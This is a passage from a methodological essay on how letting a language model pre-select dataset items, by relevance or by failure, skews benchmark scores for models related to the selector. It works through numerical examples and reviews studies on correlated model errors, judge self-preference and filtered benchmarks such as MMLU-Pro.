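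When a dataset already contains labels that raters made with a model's help, its builders can leave those labels out of the scoring. For *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), experts assessed the risk of bias in 521 reports of clinical trials involving children. They worked from GPT-3.5's suggested answers for 276 of the reports and completed the other 245 by hand. The team published the assisted assessments but scored language models only on the 245 completed by hand, which excluded more than half of the reports from testing.

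## When selection favours models related to the selector

Under relevance selection, the selector keeps the pairs it predicts will come out "yes". This gives an advantage to tested models that tend to miss the same pairs as the selector, because many of the pairs they would get wrong never reach the raters. Models in the selector's own family, which share a developer, a base model or much of their training with it, are the most likely to benefit. Failure selection tends to have the opposite effect. The advantage arises even when raters don't see the selector's answers, so it adds to the inflated scores that suggested labels can produce.

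### Two equally good models

In one version of the invented dataset, the selector selects 1,600 of the 2,000 true "yes" pairs, raters make no mistakes, and the builders record every unasked pair as "no". Suppose we test two models on this dataset. Each finds 1,600 of the 2,000 true "yes" pairs and answers "yes" to 400 pairs whose true answer is "no". Measured against the true answers, both have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.80.

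The two models differ only in which pairs they find. The related model mostly finds the same pairs as the selector, so it finds 1,520 of the 1,600 that raters confirmed but only 80 of the 400 that the selector missed. The unrelated model finds 80% of each group, or 1,280 and 320. Because the dataset labels all 400 missed pairs "no", 80 of the related model's correct answers count as false alarms, compared with 320 of the unrelated model's.

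| | Related model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers that match a gold "yes" | 1,520 | 1,280 |
| "Yes" answers counted as false alarms | 480 | 720 |
| Gold "yes" pairs missed | 80 | 320 |
| Measured precision | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Measured recall | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Measured F1 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| True F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Let s be the selector's recall, a the tested model's recall on the "yes" pairs the selector kept, and b its recall on those the selector missed. The model's true recall is s × a + (1 − s) × b, but its recall measured on the dataset is a. The dataset therefore overstates recall by (1 − s) × (a − b), which for the related model is 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.20), or 15 percentage points. The overstatement can never exceed 1 − s, so a more generous cutoff, which raises s, lowers the maximum however similar the models are. The cutoff of 0.1 kept 1,900 of the 2,000 "yes" pairs, so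 no model's recall could be inflated by more than five points.

Models that are better than the selector also score lower than they should. A perfect model would answer "yes" to exactly the 2,000 true pairs, but 400 of those answers would count as wrong, giving it an F1 of 0.89. Suppose the selector is tested on the same dataset and answers "yes" to the 1,600 true pairs it caught and to 400 false ones. Its true F1 is 0.80, but its F1 on the dataset is 0.89, the same as the perfect model's.

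Leaving unasked pairs out of the scoring solves part of the problem, because the unrelated model no longer loses points for its 320 extra finds. The recall gap (95% versus 80%) remains, because recall depends only on the 1,600 gold "yes" pairs, which stay the same.

The effect on F1 then depends on the false alarms. A related model probably shares many of the selector's false alarms as well as its misses. The selector sends those pairs to raters, who label them "no", so they count against the related model. More of the unrelated model's false alarms fall on unasked pairs and drop out of the scoring. If raters judged 300 of the related model's false alarms and 100 of the unrelated model's, the related model's F1 would be 0.89 and the unrelated model's 0.86. If they judged none of the unrelated model's, the two would tie. Dropping unasked pairs can therefore make the overall comparison much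 fairer, although recall alone is still misleading.

### When the tested models wrote the replies

In many datasets, the items are replies from the models being tested. Builders collect replies from several chatbots, a selector picks out the ones that seem faulty, and raters check those.

Suppose two chatbots each write 1,000 replies, 100 of them faulty. A selector from the same model family as the first chatbot flags 60 of its faulty replies for human raters, but 85 of the second chatbot's. It might miss more of the first chatbot's faults because it makes the same factual errors, or because the text resembles its own output. If the raters confirm all the flagged faults and the dataset's builders treat every other reply as sound, the measured fault rates are 6% and 8.5%, although both true rates are 10%.

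The unrelated chatbot now appears to make over 40% more mistakes than the related one. The related chatbot could have a true fault rate of 14% and still look slightly better, with an apparent rate of 8.4%. The raters' answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because all of them are correct.

Scoring only the replies that raters saw doesn't fix this. If the selector also sends 60 sound replies from each chatbot, raters find faults in 60 of 120 replies from the related chatbot (50%) and 85 of 145 from the other (59%). Both rates are far too high, and the order is still wrong.

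### How much models' errors overlap

The related and unrelated models in the first example are extremes. The correlation between the pairs a model finds and those the selector finds is 0.75 for the related model and 0 for the unrelated one, where 1 means identical finds and 0 means no more overlap than chance. If the selector and the tested model each find 80% of the true "yes" pairs, the number of the model's finds with a gold "yes" is 1,280 + 320 × the correlation. The measured F1 is twice that number divided by 3,600, which is the sum of the model's 2,000 "yes" answers and the 1,600 gold ones.

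Recent measurements put most real models somewhere in between. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared the errors of 15 models from nine families, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, on questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. The table converts these papers' error correlations into F1 scores for the invented dataset, where every model's true F1 is 0.80.

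| Test | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | F1, related model | F1, unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.528 | 0.459 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.783 | 0.779 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.436 | 0.389 | 0.789 | 0.780 |
| Bugaud, images | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.830 | 0.805 |

The related model's advantage is between 0.004 and 0.025, compared with 0.13 in the worked example. Models from different developers already share so many errors that a model outside the selector's family is at only a fairly small disadvantage. The largest advantage comes from a collection in which one family included three fine-tuned versions of the same model. An advantage of 0.01 or 0.02 could still change the order of closely matched models.

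The conversion is rough because it assumes that errors overlap as much on rare "yes" pairs as on exam-style questions, which these studies didn't test. The overlap also depends on the task. When Kohli had the same nine models choose the better of two replies, the difference between same-family and cross-family correlations rose from 0.047 to 0.109, which would convert to about 0.02 in F1.

The advantage may be much larger if the selector itself is among the tested models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. On one set of questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. The gap was similar on the other three sets. The formula above doesn't cover errors in numerical estimates, but these results suggest that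 dataset builders should worry more about testing the selector than about testing related models.

A model's accuracy can predict shared errors better than a shared developer does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas guessing among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. A shared developer raised this agreement by about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer and a shared base model each added about seven points.

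For pre-selection, what matters is how often two models are wrong about the same pairs. These figures measure something slightly different, since two models that are both wrong on a yes/no question always give the same answer. But the results suggest that a strong selector could favour other strong models, whoever made them.

Models with unrelated names can also be very similar. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

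High correlations between models' errors don't always come from a blind spot peculiar to those models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Similarly, some "yes" pairs are so hard to recognise that nearly every model misses them, and their absence from the dataset gives little advantage to any one model.

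### Models that judge their relatives

A selector that makes the same test errors as related models may or may not overlook faults in their writing. The closest evidence comes from studies in which models score other models' replies.

A judge can give its own family high scores simply because that family writes better replies. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses a regression to separate quality from favouritism. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers, which people also scored on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The regression predicts the score a judge gives from the human score, the judge's general leniency and the quality being scored. It also estimates how many extra points the judge gives to its own answers and to those of other models in its family.

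GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own answers than on others of similar quality, mainly when it judged whether they were faithful to the source. The assumption that a selector notices fewer faults in related models is therefore reasonable for some families but not all. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models, and a gap of 0.02 between two models' average scores was comparable to the bias.

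The method depends on the human scores measuring quality well. The raters' agreement was fairly low by one standard measure (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. If the human scores miss real differences in quality, those differences can show up in the regression as favouritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, and got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from models in other families.

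*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from all four open-weight model families tested favoured replies from their own family, even though no judge scored its own text. A family's replies received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges. Controlling for human preferences hardly changed the result. The judges also predicted their own family's text better, assigning each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, which is consistent with judges preferring familiar text but doesn't prove it.

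Relatedness can also come from training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe three ways a judge can be related to the model that generated another model's training data: they can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same family. In the main experiment, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, from Mistral and Qwen, on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the smaller models' answers.

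Their "preference leakage score" measures how much better each trained copy does with the judge that supplied its training data than it does on average across both judges. If a copy wins 60% of comparisons with that judge and 40% with the other, its average is 50%, and its score is 20% because 60 is a fifth more than 50. The team averages the scores of the two copies in each pair, and the results ranged from −1.5% to 37.1%. Every pair involving Gemini scored at least 13%, but those of GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero. The main experiment shows that the judges differed in a way that favoured their own copies, but it doesn't show which judge was closer to people's views, because it didn't use human judgments.

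A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers may therefore benefit when GPT-4o pre-selects the questions, even though the two models have different developers. Dataset builders often can't tell whether a model was trained this way, because developers rarely disclose all their training data.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a test of manipulative chatbot behaviour, is closer to the task of a selector that looks for faults. It used Claude, Gemini and GPT models to check replies from 14 chatbots for six kinds of manipulation, and compared how each checker judged its own family with how the other two judged it. The checkers were generally consistent, but Gemini reported less brand bias in Gemini replies than the others did. Brand bias means promoting the chatbot's own maker or products, so a related model might plausibly accept it as normal. If Gemini had chosen the replies for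 people to check, they might never have seen some of this brand bias.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) compared search rankings by language models with "oracle" rankings, made by sorting passages by human relevance labels. On queries from 2019, the best oracle had an NDCG of 0.892 when scored with human labels, and the best language-model ranking had 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the oracle scored 0.864 and a ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.947.

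Balog and colleagues call this a bias towards rankers based on language models. But an oracle built from human labels will lose points with any judge that disagrees with those labels, so the reversal mainly shows that the judge and the rankers agree with each other more than with people. The experiment also can't separate a preference for models from the same family from a general similarity among language models, because all the language models in it came from Google.

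The same project found no sign that the judge preferred machine-written text. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in the oracle rankings, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores for those rankings didn't change significantly. The preference for text from related models that appears when models judge chatbot replies may therefore be weak or absent when they judge whether a passage answers a query.

### What changes when people give the labels

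A selector makes much the same kind of judgment as these judges when it estimates whether a rater would answer "yes", so it probably has similar blind spots. But people make the final judgment on the pairs it keeps, which removes some of the ways a related model can gain.

A model acting as judge marks a tested model's wrong answer as correct when the two share the false belief behind it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves in this way, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. When a model instead selects what raters see, as the UMBRELA filter does, raters can correct a false alarm it shares with the tested model, but not a shared miss, because they never see the missed item.

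Small preferences for a model's own family should also matter less in a selector than in a judge. A judge that adds 0.02 to every score for its own family affects every comparison with another family, while a selector with the same preference changes the dataset only when the extra 0.02 moves a pair across the cutoff. That happens more often when many pairs score close to the cutoff, as pairs with subtle faults might.

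No published study seems to have measured how much related models gain when a model only chooses the pairs and people supply all the labels. The nearest result is for questions written by models. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Walden and colleagues, 2026) used models to generate questions that a good report on a topic should answer, and another automatic tool to check whether reports from 59 systems answered them. The resulting ranking of systems had a tau of 0.734 with the ranking from human-written questions when Claude wrote the questions, and 0.319 when Llama did.

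Ten of the systems had used a Llama-based method that wrote its own list of questions before composing a report. These systems scored far higher than the others on the Llama questions, relative to their scores on the human-written ones. The team attributes this to circularity, meaning that the same model helped write both the reports and the test. That explanation is plausible, but Llama's questions were also less tailored to the person requesting the report, which could have lowered tau by itself. A good test would have been to run the same ten systems with Claude and check whether they then did unusually well on Claude's questions, but the team only predicts the result.

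The pooling studies provide more direct evidence that the choice of selector can affect the scores, though the selectors in those studies are search systems. The largest drop in NDCG that Nelson and colleagues found, 0.055, is about twice the largest advantage in the table of correlations, but the two measures aren't directly comparable.

### Choosing and comparing selectors

The obvious remedy is to use a selector from a model family that isn't being tested. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, recommend this for judges, but warn that some bias may remain because different families train on much of the same text.

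Kohli's results show that an outside selector could still favour one of the tested models. The three most highly correlated pairs of models all came from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. By the earlier formula, a Gemini selector would give Claude an advantage of about 0.04 in F1 over a model with the average cross-family correlation of 0.389, which is larger than any family advantage in the table. It is better to choose a selector whose errors overlap about equally with those of every tested model. Builders can check this on a small set of items that people have judged in full.

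Reserving a model family for selection also becomes harder as a dataset ages. The dataset's builders can exclude the selector's family from their own comparison, but other people will later test new models from that family on the same data. Publishing the selector's name and version would at least let those users know which scores to treat with caution.

Builders can instead use selectors from several families and send raters every pair that at least one selector picked. Suppose two selectors each find 1,600 of the 2,000 true "yes" pairs. Together they would find 1,920 if their results were independent, or about 1,770 if their results had a correlation of 0.459, the cross-family figure from Chen's mixed questions. In the correlated case, adding the second selector would recover roughly 170 of the 400 pairs the first one missed, but raters would have more questions to answer.

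Taking every selector's choices works better than having the selectors vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A majority vote drops any pair that only one selector chose, but a human rater can confirm that choice if the pair stays on the list.

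Adding more selectors eventually stops helping, because all of them get some pairs wrong. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Chen shows mathematically that you can't determine how often a whole group fails together from the correlations between pairs of models. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models in a larger collection failed together 5.2% of the time, compared with the 2.3% predicted by a standard statistical model based on those correlations. Builders who estimate a combined list's coverage from pairwise correlations may therefore overestimate it.

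A combined list is fairest when each tested family contributes one selector of similar quality. A family without a selector is in the same position as a search system that didn't contribute to the pool. Dietz and colleagues also suggest leaving out the vote of any judge related to the system being scored. Pre-selection could similarly score each model only on pairs chosen by unrelated selectors. But different models would then be scored on different pairs, so their scores would no longer be directly comparable.

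Combining lists also makes it possible to measure favouritism. Once raters have judged every pair that either of two selectors chose, the builders can reconstruct the dataset that each selector would have produced alone, at no extra rating cost. In the first worked example, with a second selector that favours the other model equally, the F1 scores would be:

| | Selector A's dataset | Selector B's dataset |
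|---|---|---|
| Model related to A | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Model related to B | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Results from Awuni and colleagues show why the comparison should follow each model across the datasets. When they compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, Qwen seemed strongly biased (0.160) and Yi hardly biased (−0.004), mostly because Qwen wrote better replies. When they instead compared different judges' support for the same family, the bias was 0.076 for both Qwen and Yi.

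Comparisons between datasets from different selectors must also account for changes that affect all models, because a weaker selector can lower every model's score. A drop of 0.05 for both models when the builders switch from selector A to selector B is not a sign of favouritism, but if one model falls by 0.13 and the other rises by 0.13, as in the table, the choice of selector determines which model scores higher.

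A model related to neither selector can serve as a reference when testing for this bias. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) tested whether Gemini and Claude were biased when they labelled 40 traits in chatbot replies. It compared how the two labelled replies from each other's families, using GPT models as the reference. The differences were statistically significant for 17 of the 40 traits for Gemini and 13 for Claude. Builders with a list of 40 questions should therefore make the comparison for each question, since an average could hide a strong bias on a few of them.

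Agreement between two selectors' datasets is evidence only against blind spots that the selectors don't share. If both selectors miss the same subtle flattery, a model that detects it will lose points in both datasets, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

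## When selection penalises models related to the selector

Failure selection, which drops test questions that models already solve, usually reverses the advantage that related models gain under relevance selection. People write the questions, review those that remain, or do both. For example, in *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran eight small models on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. Questions that the filtering models got wrong then make up a large part of the test, so models that make the same mistakes score lower than equally good models that make different ones.

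### One seat on a four-model panel

Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, answer six candidate questions, and the builders keep a question if at most one model gets it right. A and a fifth model, U, each answer four of the six correctly. The table shows which questions are kept when A is one of the four models and when U replaces it.

| Question | Correct among B, C and D | A | U | Stays if A votes | Stays if U votes |
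|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Right | Wrong | No | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | Right | Right | No | No |
| 6 | 3 | Right | Right | No | No |

With A on the panel, the test consists of questions 1, 2 and 3, and A gets one right while U gets two. With U on the panel, it consists of questions 1, 2 and 4, and A gets two right while U gets one, so each model scores lower when it is on the panel.

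A's vote matters only when exactly one of B, C and D is right, because A's answer then decides whether the total reaches two. Such a question stays in the dataset only if A gets it wrong. Replacing A's vote with U's can therefore only remove questions that A got wrong and restore questions that A got right, so A's score can't fall.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves this for any panel, threshold and set of questions. Let e be the number of questions that stay only when A votes, l the number that stay only when U votes, n the total that stay when A votes, and s A's score on the questions that stay when U votes. Taking A off the panel raises its score by:

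(e × s + l × (1 − s)) ÷ n

No term in this formula can be negative. In the example, the formula gives (1 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) ÷ 3 = 1/3, which is the difference between answering one question out of three correctly and answering two out of three correctly.

The proof applies only if the builders score the same answers they used to select the questions. Language models often answer a question differently on another try, so in a fresh run A might get question 3 right or question 4 wrong, and its penalty would probably shrink. In the extreme case, the builders keep only the questions that every panel member gets wrong. Every member then scores zero on the answers used for selection and can earn points in a later run only by answering differently.

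### When a relative does the filtering

The earliest broad evidence concerns models that share a base with the filtering model. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Their method, AFLite, uses the filtering model to turn each question into a list of numbers. Simple classifiers then predict the answer from these numbers, and AFLite removes the questions they usually get right.

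The team trained the tested models separately from the filtering models, even when both started from the same pretrained base. It then compared each model's rank on the full dataset with its rank after a model from the same base had filtered the data. No model's rank improved, and all dropped several places except the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

Some of these changes in rank could be noise. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the MNLI dataset before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it, and guessing would give about 33%. When scores are that close together, a few questions can reorder the models, and even unrelated models changed rank depending on which model did the filtering. But noise alone should have moved some of the middle-ranked models up, so the shared base is the more likely explanation for the falls.

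Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect when people write questions to fool a particular model. In two rounds of the ANLI dataset, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-large. Most other models scored about at chance on those rounds, while RoBERTa-large scored well below chance. The team is cautious about this result because few such datasets exist.

### How large the penalty is

Li measured the penalty using stored results. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, has published results for each task from 124 models, and an archive holds similar results for MMLU. Li drew random panels of different sizes from these models and applied the selection rules of two existing benchmarks. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel solve, and MMLU-Pro drops questions that more than half answer correctly.

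For each panel member, Li built two tests, replacing that member with an outside model for the first and replacing a different member with the same model for the second. The penalty is the member's score on the first test minus its score on the second. Because the same outside model joins the panel both times, the difference comes mainly from whether the member voted, although the two tests may also differ a little in difficulty.

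On BigCodeBench, a panel member lost 4.07 percentage points when the panel had eight models and 0.39 when it had 96. On MMLU, it lost 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. Doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty on BigCodeBench. The reduction was somewhat smaller on MMLU, where going from four models to 64 cut the penalty by a factor of about 9.5, compared with 16 if each doubling had halved it.

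Larger panels did not remove the part of the penalty that came from a member's relatives. Li grouped models into lines, such as Qwen or Mistral, by name. With 64 models, the MMLU penalty was about 1.7 points when the other panel members from the same line were also removed, compared with 1.0 when only the member itself was removed. A large random panel contains more models from any one line, which offsets the smaller weight of each vote.

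Another comparison tested whether the penalty carries over to answers that weren't used as votes. BigCodeBench gives each task in two forms, a detailed description and a shorter instruction. Li used the panel members' answers to the detailed form as votes, then scored the members on their answers to the short form. With eight models on the panel, members lost 1.24 points on the short form, compared with 4.05 on the answers used as votes. The scores of ten models outside the panel hardly changed, so members lost 1.22 points relative to them.

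About a third of the penalty carried over at every panel size Li tried, whichever form of the task supplied the votes. That third reflects weaknesses that recur when the task is worded differently, while the rest seems specific to the answers used as votes. If builders reran the same prompts, more than a third might carry over, because the task would not change.

The last comparison covered models that never voted but were related to models on the panel. For each of seven lines, Li built pairs of eight-model panels. One panel had four models from the line, and the other kept one of them and replaced the other three with models of similar pass rate from other lines. Li then scored the line's non-voting models on the short-form tasks and compared them with models of similar ability from lines whose seats had not changed.

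The non-voting relatives lost 0.66 points when their line held half of the panel. Li detected a loss for six of the seven lines, ranging from 0.33 to almost exactly one point. For the seventh, Mistral, the estimated loss was 0.40, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Li had decided in advance to count only effects of at least one point as material, and so describes the loss as detectable but small. The 0.66-point loss comes from comparing panels with four relatives to panels with one, so the loss compared with having none could be larger.

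Li calls these analyses exploratory. They cover two benchmarks, with a single stored run for each model and prompt form. Models were sorted into lines by name, which may not reflect how developers built them. The panels were random, whereas builders choose their panels, often from a few convenient or well-known models. The statistical ranges account only for the choice of questions, not the choice of models. The direction of the penalty for voting is mathematically certain when the voting answers are scored, but its size could be quite different on another benchmark.

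This kind of penalty also doesn't necessarily change a ranking noticeably. BigCodeBench-Hard kept 148 of the 1,140 tasks, and 935 of 11,628 pairs of models were ranked in a different order on those tasks than on the full set. Random sets of 148 tasks usually reversed between 615 and 975 pairs. The released benchmark is near the top of that range, and Li found that none of its reversals was statistically clear.

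### The questions MMLU-Pro kept

The eight models that filtered MMLU-Pro were four Llama 2 models, two Yi models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, so Llama 2 models had half the votes. Because the votes are not available, Li looked for original MMLU questions that appear in MMLU-Pro with the same wording, and found 6,580 out of 14,042. The archive has results on the original questions for five of the eight filter models.

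Li compared the five filter models with systems of similar overall accuracy that were not used in the filtering. Relative to their scores on all the questions, the filter models did 1.68 points worse on the retained questions than the comparable systems did. Li also tested 53,130 groups of five uninvolved systems, and none showed a gap that large. These results came from different runs than the votes used for filtering, so the gap can't be due only to scoring the same answers twice.

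The results varied widely between models. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points, Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B each lost about one, while Yi-6B did about one point better than expected. Without Llama-2-13b, the average loss would be about 0.8 points. On MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which have up to ten answer options instead of four, six filter models lost an average of 1.57 points. This result is less convincing because about 14% of the groups of uninvolved systems showed a gap at least as large.

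Filtering changed the ranking much more than choosing questions at random would have. Among the five filter models and 70 uninvolved systems, 261 of 2,775 pairs came out in a different order on the retained questions than on the full set, compared with 16 to 39 for random sets. But most of these changes involved systems that scored close to chance, which is 25%. The 31 weakest uninvolved systems scored between 24% and 27% on the retained questions. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, only seven of 595 pairs changed order, no more than with random sets. Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the results, so this last comparison needs some caution.

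The clearest reversals appeared when Li added 79 systems that other developers had built from the filter models. In 36 pairs, the order changed by a statistically clear margin, and the system that fell behind was always a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Greater difficulty alone probably doesn't explain this. Of the 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an uninvolved system, 315 changed order, compared with 34 to 44 in sets of questions matched on subject, estimated difficulty and correct answer option. The matched sets were still up to about two points easier.

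These results cannot be attributed to the model filter alone, because a second stage of selection followed it. Experts removed questions with missing information or an unsuitable format and checked the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro also searched for options marked as wrong that might be right, and the experts reviewed what it found. Among the questions from MMLU, Wang and colleagues report 350 incorrect answers, 385 bad questions and 1,953 correct options marked as wrong.

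MMLU-Pro's release doesn't show whether the filter or the reviewers removed a missing question. If the filter started with the same 14,042 questions, it kept 8,156, so nearly 1,600 more disappeared or changed wording afterwards. The review would have added to the Llama 2 models' apparent penalty if they did unusually well on those questions, and hidden some of it if they did badly. The builders could show which happened by publishing the eight models' votes and a list of the questions the reviewers removed.

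### Who filters current benchmarks

Builders still use failure selection, but their rules vary widely in strictness. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 expert-level questions and rejected submissions that leading models could answer. *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts* (2025) removed 234 of 551 questions because models could guess the answers from superficial clues. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI research assistants, filtered out questions that models might answer from memory. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a collection whose contributors had to find mathematical questions that several models could not solve.

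*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent example, and its questions are meant to be easy for people. The researchers wrote short tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, and kept those that at least one model got wrong.

| Benchmark | Filtering models | A question stays if |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Eight small open models | No more than four answer correctly |
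| Humanity's Last Exam | Leading models of the time | The models fail to answer it |
| Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts | Three small OpenAI models | All three answer wrongly |
| HeurekaBench, multiple choice | GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | At least one answers wrongly |
| Benchmarks in Leipzig | Five models | No more than three answer correctly |
| Humanity's First Exam, original questions | Five Gemini, Claude and GPT models | At least one model errs in at least one of four tries |

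The models in the Korean physics panel all came from one developer, which makes it more concentrated than any panel in Li's comparison of lines. MMLU-Pro also ranked some of its own filter models. In its main results, Gemma-7B scored 33.7% and Mistral-7B 30.9%, alongside models that were not used as filters. Li's estimates suggest a penalty of about one point for each, and adding it back would not move either model up the list. The possible error is therefore minor for these two, but it could matter for models whose scores are closer to those ranked above them.

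Humanity's First Exam mostly separates the models that tested its questions from the models it ranks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 tested the original questions. The team then wrote four variants of each question and added Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 to the panel that tested them. None of these seven models appears in the main ranking of 18, although five appear in a separate list of older models. Sixteen of the 18 ranked models came out after the team finished collecting questions.

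The separation is incomplete because the answers of some tested models influenced later steps. The team used these answers to audit the questions and to decide which variant to drop from each family (an original question and its variants). Unless the audit had flagged a variant, the team dropped a redundant one that models passed most often, which is a small second round of failure selection. Kelly and colleagues disclose this and point out that newer models do about equally well on the original questions and the variants. This is only weak reassurance, since almost the same panel filtered both.

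The final panel had three Gemini models, three Claude models and one GPT model, and GPT models hold four of the top six places in the ranking. Either a penalty for related models or better GPT models would produce this pattern. On single attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time and the best Claude model, Fable 5.2, 93.4%. This 4.4-point gap is several times larger than the loss Li found for models related to half of a panel. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different rules, but it suggests that something other than the penalty causes most of the gap.

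### Hard questions and faulty ones

Failure selection can greatly raise the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and the filter removes 80% of the sound questions but none of the faulty ones. The remaining test has 190 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share has risen from 5% to 21%.

In an audit of a bioengineering test, *BioEVAL* (2026), the questions that models failed often had problems. Experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly, mixed with 20 that every model had answered correctly. They recommended keeping only four of the hard questions unchanged, compared with 15 of the easy ones. Reviewers often cited ambiguous wording or more than one defensible answer.

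Human review catches many but not all of these problems. For Humanity's First Exam, four people tried each original question, and the team dropped any that fewer than three solved. An audit then removed 115 of the 251 remaining question families for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Humanity's Last Exam had two stages of expert review before release, yet *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 closely checked physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

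Some of the remaining questions may have no single right answer. On two of their datasets, Phang and colleagues could compare five annotators' votes on each question. The stronger the filtering model, the less the annotators had agreed on the questions that remained. A ranking based on such questions can depend on which answer won a three-to-two vote.

### Why builders filter anyway

The case for failure selection is that questions every leading model can answer don't distinguish between those models. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam because models were scoring above 90% on MMLU and similar tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, which removes easy questions and also has more answer options and new questions from other sources.

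Dropping easy questions can leave the ranking of models unchanged. Suppose two models answer 950 and 940 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both solve the same 900. Without those 900, their scores are 50 and 40 out of 100. The gap grows from one percentage point to ten, but the order stays the same. The order can change only if the filter drops questions that one tested model solves and another doesn't. The filter can't rule this out for models tested later, because it uses only the filter models' answers. Even among the eight filter models in MMLU-Pro, up to three could have failed a question that was removed as too easy.

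A wider gap isn't necessarily stronger evidence, either. In the example, the leading model is ahead by the same ten questions before and after filtering. Li describes a similar result from *Coding agents have converged* (2026), in which Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. They used only the tasks that some but not all of the top 20 had solved. The scores spread out and three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but the difference between any two neighbours was still too uncertain to show which was better.

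The extra difficulty may not last long. The panel for Humanity's First Exam filtered its questions between May and July 2026, and by November the top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues separate the models more with a stricter score, which counts a family of four related questions as solved only if a model answers each one correctly four times in a row. The top five average 85.8% on this measure. Dataset builders could use such a score to make an easy test harder without selecting questions based on particular models' mistakes.

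### Bigger, broader and separate panels

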